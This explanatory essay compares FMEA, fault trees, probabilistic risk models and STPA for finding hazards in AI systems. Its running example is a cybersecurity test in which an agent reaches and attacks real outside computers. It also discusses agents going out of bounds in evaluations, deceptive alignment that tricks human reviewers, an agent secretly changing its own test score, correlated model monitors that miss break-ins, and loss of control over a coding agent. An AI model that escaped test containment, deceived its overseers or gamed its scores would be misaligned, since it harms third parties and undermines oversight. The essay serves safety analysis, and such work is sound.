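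The researchers also asked 56 other staff to review the results. Only three replied, all senior doctors, and one named further omissions, including failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age. The teams' ratings did no better than their lists. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Staff report so few incidents that it is hard to know who was right.

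How far the hospital findings apply to engineering depends on what the engineers are analysing. Someone studying a standard valve can look up how thousands of similar valves have failed, while the hospital teams relied largely on their own experience of a process carried out by people. We therefore can't assume that aircraft makers have the same 41% miss rate. The objection to the RPN, however, is mathematical and applies to any industry that uses it.

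AI testing looks more like analyzing a hospital than a valve, because it involves people following procedures, an agent that can respond in many ways, and few records of past failures. The results may also go out of date quickly. Shebl and colleagues warn that an FMEA stays valid only until treatments and guidelines change. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a new model, tool or collection of documents can invalidate earlier evidence about an AI system.

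### FMEA for machine learning

Rismani and colleagues studied whether people in the AI industry would want to use FMEA. In the summer of 2022 they interviewed 30 practitioners who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewers introduced FMEA and STPA, the method for finding unsafe interactions, and asked for first impressions. They concluded that both methods could provide useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Because the participants were reacting to a description, the study is better evidence of whether people would use FMEA than of how many failures it would find.

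Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) report in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers rarely use either method for products with machine-learning components. They attribute this to the time involved and the need for highly experienced safety engineers.

Developers who want to try it can now start from existing lists. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists 15 failure modes for applications built on language models, divided into failures of reasoning, input and context, and the surrounding system. Pan and colleagues offer a table of 12, with causes, warning signs and controls for each. One of these, "evaluation-containment failure", is almost exactly the hazard in the cybersecurity test. Its causes include an unintended route out of the test and an overlap with real targets, and the suggested controls include a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation.

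Pan and colleagues published this in September 2026 and cite the recent incidents, so the row records a failure that had already happened. It should help the next team, but it isn't evidence that a team using FMEA in the spring would have anticipated the failure.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply FMEA to deceptive alignment, which is much harder to observe. In this failure mode, a model only appears to have the goals its developers wanted. They analyse the mechanism meant to align the model with human wishes, such as training on human feedback, and list as one cause that training "rewards outputs that trick human reviewers". They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. The row describes the concern clearly, but the occurrence rating is not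 based on a failure rate, and the analysts had to know about deceptive alignment before they could include it.

The radiotherapy system studied by Nair and colleagues gives a better idea of how FMEA works on a real AI product. The system outlines organs and tumours on a scan and produces a treatment plan, which clinical staff then check. An early expert analysis of one type of treatment listed 68 failure modes, and another of the wider workflow listed 290. Nair and colleagues then had staff with at least three years' experience of the system use four language models to look for more. The models produced 190 suggestions. After removing duplicates and anything irrelevant or too vague, the team kept 79 that did not appear in the earlier analyses.

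The list of 290 failure modes was incomplete, but experts rated most of the additions as minor. Their average risk priority number (RPN) was 36, and only three exceeded the earlier study's high-risk threshold of 125. All three concerned responsibility. In the highest-rated, with an RPN of 360, users skip their own quality checks because they assume the software has already done them.

Even the number 79 depends on how analysts separate one failure mode from another. The earlier study had listed staff skipping a necessary quality check because they trusted the automation too much. Nair and colleagues counted the same omission as new because they attributed it to confusion about who was responsible. That distinction may help someone designing training, but another team could reasonably have merged the two, so counts of new failure modes are an unreliable measure of how much a search has added.

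The language models also rated risk higher than the experts did. Their average RPN was 110, about three times the experts' average, mainly because they gave higher ratings for severity and for the chance of missing a failure. The experts scored the failures without looking at the models' ratings. Clinical users in South Africa found several of the suggestions plausible, although they had not encountered most of them in practice.

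*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) used FMEA's ratings to sort problems that automatic monitors had already flagged in an AI system for auditing documents. Because the problems had already been detected, it replaced detectability with exposure, which covers how far a failure spreads and how long it lasts. The sorting rules sent 243 serious findings to people and 10,210 lesser ones to automatic tracking.

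Some of the documents also contained planted errors, but the monitors' results for these looked the same as for clean documents because defects in how the system's stages fitted together had masked the errors. An FMEA that rates each failure separately can easily miss this, because the detectability of one failure may depend on whether another has been fixed.

### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA and other methods from hardware safety do not suit AI. A physical component may fail at random, for instance from radiation damage, and engineers can measure how often this happens. Software fails because of its design, and measuring random breakdowns will not reveal design faults. For example, two parts of a program may interfere with each other whenever certain conditions arise, and this fault stays until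 someone changes the design.

Khlaaf argues that machine learning adds a further difficulty, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. They can't work out its behaviour from the design, as they could with a valve. Khlaaf also objects that FMEA focuses on defects in individual components and so misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

Red teams can measure how often a model misbehaves, but the rate they find is specific to the test. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds far less often when its instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. An analyst who entered a single number in the occurrence column would hide the exercises' most useful finding, which is how much the instructions affect the rate.

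But FMEA doesn't have to include rates. Testers can ask what happens if the tool interface cuts off a result, even if they don't know how often that will happen. They can also apply FMEA to the procedures around a model and use other methods for the model itself. SAE International says its standard applies to "any product, process, or software". The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Khlaaf accepts that FMEA has a place inside a broader framework that deals with the behaviour of the whole system.

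*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies FMEA to the process of developing a machine-learning model. It divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and lists ways that each could go wrong. For example, engineers who collect data too slowly may train a self-driving vehicle's model on data from the wrong season. Analysts can find and prevent this failure without knowing anything about the model's internals.

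A year later, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added two steps. One comes at the start and covers defining the problem and analysing hazards in the whole system, which partly addresses Khlaaf's objection. The other covers how developers construct the correct answers or the rewards used in training. Before this, a team could complete the template without reaching a step devoted to rewards, which is where deceptive alignment begins in the example by Touzet and colleagues. The paper also introduced new rating criteria because the traditional ones were ambiguous for machine learning.

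Analysts can treat the testing of a model as a process too. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) does this for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. A failure mode here is a condition under which someone might draw the wrong conclusion about a model from its results. Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark's designers earn a better score by showing what they have done to reduce the likelihood or severity. This puts the burden of proof on the designers, which seems sensible when nobody has reliable failure rates.

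For the cybersecurity test, the steps might include setting up the network, confirming that it is sealed, writing the briefing and reading the log. Applying "does nothing" to the confirmation step shows that the agent could reach the internet, and testers can find this hazard without a theory of how agents behave. Anthropic later concluded that its models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and the process analysis is less help in finding that failure. It would fit under "does the wrong thing" in the agent's part of the worksheet, but only if someone on the team had thought of it.

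## Fault trees and probabilistic risk models

Several things usually have to go wrong in the same run for the agent in the cybersecurity test to break into a stranger's computer. Engineers use fault trees to work out such combinations. They start with one bad outcome and work backwards to its causes, the reverse of FMEA. According to Boyer's (2018) NASA slides, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Boeing and Bell Labs developed the method around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons.

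### Building a tree from one outcome

The outcome at the top of the tree is called the top event. For the cybersecurity test, we can take this to be the agent acting on a real outside system during a run. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) tells analysts to "think small" and look only for the immediate causes of each event. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The water company may have shut off the supply, but an analyst who jumps straight to that explanation could overlook a burst pipe.

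Analysts connect each event to its causes with a gate. An AND gate means that all the causes have to occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The analysts stop at basic events, which they don't break down further.

In the example, the network has to be open, the agent has to carry on despite signs that its target is real, and the supervisor has to fail to stop it. These three events go under an AND gate. The network might be open because someone entered a wrong setting or because the firewall reset after a power cut, so those causes go under an OR gate.

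A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a combination that is no longer enough. This tree has two minimal cut sets:

- Someone enters a wrong setting, the agent carries on and the supervisor does not stop it.
- The firewall resets, the agent carries on and the supervisor does not stop it.

Minimal cut sets are useful even without probabilities. A set with only one event is a single point of failure, which the FAA almost never accepts for a catastrophic condition. A set of identical parts, such as three valves of the same model, shows that one defect could disable them all.

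The tree depends heavily on how the analysts word the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a pipe with two valves in a row. If the top event is "no flow", one blocked valve or an empty source is enough to cause it. If the top event is "unwanted flow", the source has to release water and both valves have to let it through, so the tree for the same pipe has AND gates instead of OR gates. The handbook warns that analysts define the top event wrongly "a surprising number of times", often because they never checked it with the person who needed the analysis.

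### Adding probabilities

All the probabilities for the cybersecurity test here are illustrative. Suppose a wrong setting leaves the network open in 0.7% of runs and a firewall reset does so in 0.3%. For rare events, the probabilities under an OR gate roughly add up, so the network is open in 1% of runs. If the agent then carries on 20% of the time and the supervisor fails to stop it half the time, the probability of the top event is

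$$0.01 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.001,$$

or one run in a thousand.

This multiplication is correct only if each figure takes the earlier events into account. With $N$ for the open network, $A$ for the agent carrying on and $S$ for the supervisor not stopping it,

$$P(N \text{ and } A \text{ and } S) = P(N) \times P(A \mid N) \times P(S \mid N \text{ and } A).$$

The last term is the probability that the supervisor does nothing when the network is open and the agent has carried on. It may be much higher than the rate at which supervisors overlook ordinary problems, because the supervisor has read the same briefing as the agent, and a false statement that convinces one may well convince the other. If the shared briefing raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the total becomes 0.0018.

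The correction is small because the supervisor was already a weak safeguard. Even if the supervisor never intervened, the total would rise only to 0.002. Shared causes produce much larger errors in a calculation that multiplies several small probabilities.

### Failures with a shared cause

Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a system that fails only if three identical components all fail, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the system fails one time in a billion. But if 1% of component failures come from something that also disables the other two, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the system fails about one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

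In a similar example from Boyer, 4.7% of valve failures have a shared cause. With two valves, this raises the probability of losing both from 1 in a million to about 48 in a million. With three, it raises the probability of losing all of them from 1 in a billion to about 47 in a million. The third valve therefore adds almost no protection, although a more detailed model that Boyer mentions lowers the three-valve figure to 26 in a million. This is a good reason for the FAA's policy of treating several failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent.

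Risk analysts use "common cause failure" narrowly, for shared causes that nobody has modelled individually. The failure of a power supply shared by several computers does not count, because analysts can put it in the tree as its own event. They can do the same with the false briefing if they know about it. Engineers estimate the common-cause percentage from records of similar parts failing together. It provides a small allowance for unknown causes, but only for unknown causes of failures already in the tree.

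AI developers face the same problem when they use copies of one model to check each other. Suppose the testers replace the supervisor with three copies of a model, each of which misses one break-in in ten. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only one break-in in a thousand. But the copies had the same training and read the same log and briefing. If half of each copy's misses come from causes that affect all three, they will all miss about 5% of break-ins, 50 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

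Copies of a model are worse than valves in one respect, because valves have small manufacturing differences and the copies are identical. A model's answers vary somewhat at random, so a second copy can catch a careless slip, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that follows from the training or the briefing. A model from another company would probably be a better check. A check that doesn't depend on the briefing, such as a device that detects any traffic leaving the test network, would be better still.

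Jackson, Raman and colleagues report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, usually without justification. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts and concentrates on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. An AI model that is good at writing malware, they point out, is probably also good at evading detection, so several steps of an attack become easier at once. Modelling these connections is hard because a risk model with $n$ parameters has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might be related, which means 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. The extra parameters needed to describe the connections may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them, which is an argument for keeping risk models small.

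### The missing branch

Suppose the tool interface runs on a server with its own internet connection, and the agent can sometimes run commands on that server. Nobody on the team thought of this. Through this path, the agent acts on a real outside system in 0.5% of runs, even when the test network is perfectly sealed.

| What the tree includes | Calculation | Probability per run |
|---|---|---|
| Open network, with an independent supervisor | 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.001 |
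| Open network, with a briefing that misleads both | 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.0018 |
| The same, plus the route through the tool interface | 0.0018 + 0.005 | 0.0068 |

The risk from the forgotten branch is nearly three times the total the team calculated. Refining the estimates for the network, the agent and the supervisor would not bring the team any closer to the right total. The team would also wrongly conclude from the incomplete tree that sealing the test network would eliminate the risk. Sealing it would only reduce the risk from 0.0068 to 0.005.

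Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that the faults in a tree are "not exhaustive" and cover only those the analyst considers realistic. Some gaps are visible, however. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that analysts can mark an event as undeveloped if they have not examined its causes, either because these are outside the scope or because there is no data. A reviewer can then ask about that event, but analysts cannot mark a missing branch if they don't know it should be there.

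FMEA, which works in the opposite direction from a fault tree, may help. The handbook warns against building a fault tree by combining FMEA rows, because the rows lack a tree's logical structure, but it recommends using FMEA to check the tree. In the cybersecurity test, one of the 20 pairings on the full worksheet is "the tool interface does more than it should". An analyst who considered it carefully might notice the server's internet connection and find that the tree had no branch for it. A less careful analyst might fill in the row with another example and miss the connection.

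The other limitation is that the team must choose the top event before the analysis starts. An agent that secretly changed its own test score would not appear in this tree, however carefully the team drew it, because changing a score does not involve an outside system. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using both deductive methods such as fault trees, which show how a given outcome could arise, and inductive methods such as FMEA, which help to show what outcomes are possible.

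Choosing the top events is easier for some systems than others. Analysts of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, drew only three trees, one each for accidental motor ignition, inadvertent programmed launch and faulty launch. According to the handbook, these gave a complete overview of a complex system. A missile has one purpose and a few obvious catastrophic failures, but nobody has a comparably short list for a general-purpose AI model.

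### The case for calculating risk

A probabilistic risk assessment combines many fault trees into a model of a whole mission or plant. Analysts usually connect them with event trees, which trace what could follow an initiating event such as a leak. At each branch, the crew or a safety system either succeeds or fails, and analysts can use a fault tree to estimate the probability of failure. A full assessment of the Space Shuttle could include hundreds of fault trees and tens of thousands of accident sequences.

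Engineers value these models largely because they can use them to rank contributors to risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the probability of the top event. Boyer presents a NASA ranking in which the largest risk is debris hitting the vehicle in orbit, with a 1 in 300 chance of killing the crew. This scenario accounts for 30% of the total risk.

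NASA was slow to adopt the approach. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back. The agency largely gave up on such calculations and relied on qualitative methods such as FMEA until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The estimate may have been too low, since Apollo did land astronauts and return them. But by giving up the calculations, NASA also lost a way to compare risks and challenge its own confidence.

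The nuclear industry had less choice about quantifying risk. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recounts how experts realised in 1966 that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers meant to contain it. Regulators could no longer argue that a severe accident was impossible, so they needed numbers to argue that it was sufficiently improbable. When work began on the first big reactor study, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study came out in 1975 to intense criticism, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings in 1979.

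Even so, the study's assumptions were explicit, so critics could challenge a particular data source or modelling choice instead of arguing about whether reactors were safe in general. Boyer adds that after the accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, people found that the study offered insights that were hard to get any other way. However, the risk estimates of the day had left out the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the accident.

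Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for AI. They think building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it forces people to state their assumptions and reveals where they lack evidence. For example, once the supervisor appears as a safeguard in the tree for the cybersecurity test, someone is likely to ask what the supervisor knows that the agent does not.

### A systematic search for AI hazards

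Fault trees are harder to apply to the AI model itself. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but can't do the same with a neural network. An AI system may also find ways to pursue its objective that its designers never considered, so the set of possible failures can grow while the system is running.

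Their framework tries to improve the search for hazards before anyone estimates probabilities. It sorts the features of an AI system into four categories: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of the world it could affect. Each category has several levels of detail, down to individual hazards. The assessors go through the features one at a time, using three techniques:

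- **Bottleneck analysis.** They hold everything else fixed and ask what harm would become possible if this one feature reached its highest plausible level.
- **Competence and incompetence.** They look for harm from the system doing something well, from doing something badly and from a mixture of the two.
- **Interactions.** They can also consider features in pairs, to find risks that neither would create alone.

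This could work well on the cybersecurity test. Unrestricted internet access is one of the framework's examples of a feature that could start a chain of harm, so assessors would have to consider what the agent might do with it. The second technique could lead them to consider an agent that is very good at hacking but bad at recognising when a target is real. Both ideas fit incidents that have since happened, though that is easy to see in hindsight.

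Wisakanto and colleagues claim that their method provides "systematic hazard coverage", but only the upper levels of the taxonomy are meant to be comprehensive. The hazards at the bottom are examples, and assessors have to add others that suit their system. A team can therefore examine every feature on the list without knowing what share of the hazards it has found. The framework has no general rule for when to stop searching within a feature, and assessors have to justify their decision. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples they are given.

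The paper's more specific claims are easier to accept. Wisakanto and colleagues say that a structured search can uncover risks that people already understand but an assessment has overlooked, and can help assessors anticipate risks they know about but don't yet understand. The engineer who knows that the firewall resets after a power cut is an example of the first kind. They acknowledge that the framework can't fully address risks that nobody knows about or understands.

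After finding a hazard, the assessors trace the steps from the AI system to the eventual harm, working forwards and backwards. They then estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. For misuse, a simple version is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

Red-teaming results can inform these estimates. If attackers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence for the probability of that step, after considering how closely the test resembles real use. The 30% is not the probability of harm, because an attacker who gets past the filter may still fail at a later step.

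The assessors choose from nine broad bands of likelihood to avoid false precision. The highest band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. They also choose one of six levels of severity, and a table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several scenarios involve the same group of features, the group gets the highest of their risk levels. This avoids averaging away a serious risk, but it gives 50 moderate risks the same score as one, whereas a fault tree would add them up.

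Experts in established fields of risk assessment reviewed the framework and liked its structure, but the 2025 paper describes the accompanying workbook as an early version in initial user testing. It reports no experiment in which teams with and without the framework searched for hazards in the same system. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so the endorsement is not independent.

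### Estimates without a track record

The worst outcomes of AI have not happened, so nobody has a base rate for them, meaning a record of how often they happen. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues note that developers of AI risk models have no equivalent. They can't show that a model of catastrophe is accurate without waiting for the catastrophes it is meant to help avoid.

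Parts of a risk model are easier to check. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure how much better novice hackers perform with an AI model's help and can compare the result with the figure in the risk model. But most of the other figures must come from expert judgement, and few people understand both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. Some researchers have therefore used language models to simulate the experts. The workshop's participants were interested but wary, partly because these estimators are built much like the systems whose risks they estimate. The same error about what such systems can do might affect both, much as the false briefing affects both the agent and the supervisor.

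Adding detail can make a poorly supported estimate look more reliable than it is. Suppose the agent in the example went out of bounds as often as GPT-6 Astra did in the UK institute's exercises, which was 12% or 0.4% of runs, depending on its instructions. Replacing 0.2 with 0.12 and keeping the supervisor's figure at 0.9 gives a top-event probability of about 1 in 900. Using 0.004 instead gives about 1 in 28,000. Splitting the agent's behaviour into ten smaller steps would make the diagram more impressive but wouldn't resolve this thirtyfold difference without evidence about each step.

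Incomplete models also tend to underestimate risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because analysts can include only some of the possible scenarios. This holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. A lower bound can be enough to show that a system is too dangerous to release, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound, which adding up the known branches can't provide.

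Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but rank the same safeguard as most helpful, and that could be enough to make a decision. The advice is sensible if the models really differ, but two teams that both left out the tool interface would both recommend sealing the network first, and their agreement would not reveal the omission.

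## Hazards that arise when no part has failed

FMEA starts from a failed part, and the branches of a fault tree usually end in something going wrong. But in the cybersecurity test, the agent could break into a stranger's computer while every part does its job. The network passes traffic as configured, the agent carries out its task, and the supervisor lets the run continue because the briefing describes every target as simulated.

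Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards like this. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control rather than a chain of failures, with broken parts as one of several possible causes.

In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers shut, as it should when a plane is in the air. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the engines pushed the plane forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

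In the lecture slides *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson attributes the accident to a conflict between the software's model of the plane and the pilots' understanding of it. The software registered the plane as still flying, while the pilots knew it had landed and expected the reversers to work. The actions of both were reasonable given the information available to each. An ordinary functional hazard assessment would probably have listed the outcome, since the sample table in SAE's guidance includes losing the ability to slow down on the ground, but it would be much less likely to reveal the sequence of events that caused it here.

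Leveson and Thomas blame accidents in which no part failed on flaws in the engineering process, which produced a design that was unsafe in conditions its designers had not allowed for. They argue that FMEA and fault trees work well when parts behave the same together as they do alone and don't affect each other through feedback loops. These conditions held closely enough for older electromechanical systems, but hold less well for systems full of software. Equipment failure can also play only a small part in heavy industry accidents. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) attributes few of the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion to random equipment failures.

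### The four stages

Analysts start by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as a death or a ruined reputation. The analysts then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the cybersecurity test, the loss is a break-in at an outsider's computer, and one hazard is that the agent can reach such a computer during a run. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must not be able to reach outside computers during a run.

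The second stage is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. It issues commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. Here is a simple control structure for the test, written as a table:

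| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Give the briefing | Agent | Results of the run |
| Agent | Send commands | Tool interface | Results of the commands |
| Tool interface | Carry out commands | Test network | Replies from the machines |
| Supervisor | Stop the run | Agent | Log of commands |

In the third stage, the analysts ask four questions about each control action. Could it be unsafe if the controller doesn't give it, if the controller does give it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough? For the supervisor's order to stop a run, the answers might be:

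| Question | When the stop order is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent is attacking a real computer and the supervisor does not stop it. |
| Given | The agent has realised its mistake and is removing a malicious package from a public site. The order interrupts it, and the package stays up. |
| Mistimed | The supervisor gives the order after the agent has already broken in. |
| Wrong duration | The run restarts automatically before anyone has sealed the network. |

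The second row is easy to overlook because stopping usually seems safe. It suggests that someone needs to clean up after a stopped run, but it does not mean that supervisors should hesitate to stop one.

Finally, the analysts trace the causes of each unsafe control action. The supervisor might not give the order because they read in the briefing that all the targets are simulated. The log might list network addresses without their owners, or reach the supervisor late. The supervisor might need a manager's permission first. Even if the supervisor gives the order promptly, the tool interface might finish the commands already in its queue.

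The FMEA worksheet and the fault tree already included a supervisor who fails to stop the agent in time. With STPA, analysts look more closely at why the supervisor fails, which determines the remedy. A more attentive supervisor would not help much if the log can't show that a target is real. An alarm for outgoing traffic would help, as would a stop order that also cuts the network connection.

### Leveson's claim

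Leveson's claim that STPA finds "unknown unknowns" early, before they appear in operation, rests on comparisons with older methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. They add that it took much less time and money. In some cases, they write, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. In her slides, Leveson mentions "hundreds of evaluations", all of which favoured STPA.

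The comparisons in which the accident was hidden from the analysts could be very good evidence, because the analysts could not work backwards from it. But the handbook does not report how many of these comparisons there were or how many analysts took part. It omits references on purpose and directs readers to workshop presentations, so the claim is hard to assess from the handbook alone.

Other comparisons have clearer results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes one that examined a procedure for changing an aircraft's altitude over oceans. STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. Another study compared STPA with the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft. STPA found all the causes in the fault trees and some new ones. However, Sulaman and colleagues point out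 that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA.

A more basic problem with counting extra findings is that a second analysis usually finds something new whichever method it uses. The two hospital teams both used FMEA, yet each found many failures that the other missed. If the second team had used STPA, people might have credited STPA with the new findings. A fair test has to give different people the same system and information, and ideally have several teams use each method.

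### Two independent comparisons

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, came closest to such a test. They randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it, and did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

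The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote and sorted them into types, such as a missing input or missing feedback.

| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. STPA also took significantly longer, which does not fit Leveson and Thomas's claim that it is much cheaper. Per minute of work, the STPA groups reported only about 10% more requirements than the FMEA groups, but still about 45% more than the fault-tree groups. Most of these students were new to safety analysis, so people with more practice might well be faster.

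Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of correct answers found. Here it is each method's share of everything the groups reported, and the three shares add up to 100%. Nobody had a list of the requirements the systems needed, so we can't tell from the experiment how many each method missed. A longer list could also include more requirements of little value. The 21 students worked in groups, so the comparison uses only nine reports, three for each method.

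Sulaman and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They studied a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, who had experience with safety-critical systems, then applied FMEA using the same documents but without seeing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they spent roughly the same amount of time.

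STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards after the researchers matched the two lists. STPA missed eight of the 30. The paper's text puts the number found only by STPA at nine, but its hazard-by-hazard comparison shows 11, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards.

One of the eight hazards that STPA missed was that the system might fail to switch from automatic to manual braking, which the FMEA analyst gave the highest possible severity rating. FMEA missed cases in which the car brakes automatically for no reason. STPA leads fairly directly to these because analysts check whether a command could be unsafe when given. But three of STPA's 11 extra hazards were versions of this problem, so STPA's lead depends partly on how finely the analysts divided the hazards.

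The researchers found no clear difference in the types of hazard each method identified. Two of the 11 hazards found only by STPA involved interactions between components, compared with none of the eight found only by FMEA, but these numbers are too small to show much. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals.

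Because only one analyst used each method, the study can't separate the method's effect from the analyst's. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. Together with the student experiment, it suggests that STPA is good for identifying causes and may produce a longer list of requirements. Neither study supports using STPA alone. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods complemented each other. Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, similarly proposed adding STPA to aviation's standard development process instead of replacing that process.

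### Three applications to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested whether STPA could be applied to AI, using three very different systems. The first predicts sepsis in premature babies and leaves the decision to a doctor. The second sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each dose. The third is a set of image generators that artists use to plan videos.

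The information available differed a good deal between systems. For the sepsis system, the lead researcher had a preliminary meeting with its developer and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, the information came from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

The researchers found that all four stages worked but needed adapting. For example, people broadly agree that a plane crash is a loss but disagree about which effects of an image generator count as harm. Analysts also have to draw a control structure around a model whose capabilities are uncertain and whose workings are hard to inspect. The researchers used their experience to write a guideline called PHASE, in which they report that the approach helps analysts find hazards that build up from separate small problems, consider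 social causes, trace who could prevent a harm and keep watching for new hazards. They observed these benefits while using the method themselves, and no other team analysed the same systems with FMEA or without a method for comparison.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined the risk that an AI agent running research experiments inside an AI company might leak the company's confidential code. He identified six losses and 18 hazards, drew the control structure and asked the four questions about each control action. He then traced the causes of four unsafe control actions, chosen to illustrate a range of problems.

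Some of the causes were technical, such as a software bug, and others were human or organisational. In one, security staff might delay a shutdown order much like the supervisor's because they lacked the authority to overrule managers who wanted the research finished. Testing the model alone would not reveal this cause, because it lies in how the company makes decisions.

Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. His analysis made explicit several factors that the sketch had not addressed, but the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same factors. As evidence that STPA can be practical with limited staff time, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents.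 The incident count was a retrospective estimate, and the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services rather than AI.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar setting, in which a frontier developer uses an AI coding agent on its own software. They examined how the developer could lose the ability to restrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. They based a generic developer on the public documents of several real ones, so their findings do not describe any one of them.

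They set fault trees aside because the method traces an outcome to failures of individual parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They set FMEA aside because it examines how components fail individually and is less suited to risks that arise from their interactions. They also rejected probability models for this purpose, partly because there is no established way to divide the path to a loss of control into measurable steps.

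The researchers made this choice on principle and did not try the older methods on the same company. The objection to fault trees is also a little too strong. The fault tree for the cybersecurity test could include a supervisor misled by the briefing, which is not a component failure. STPA's advantage is that it prompts analysts to look for such a cause, whereas a fault tree can record it once someone has thought of it.

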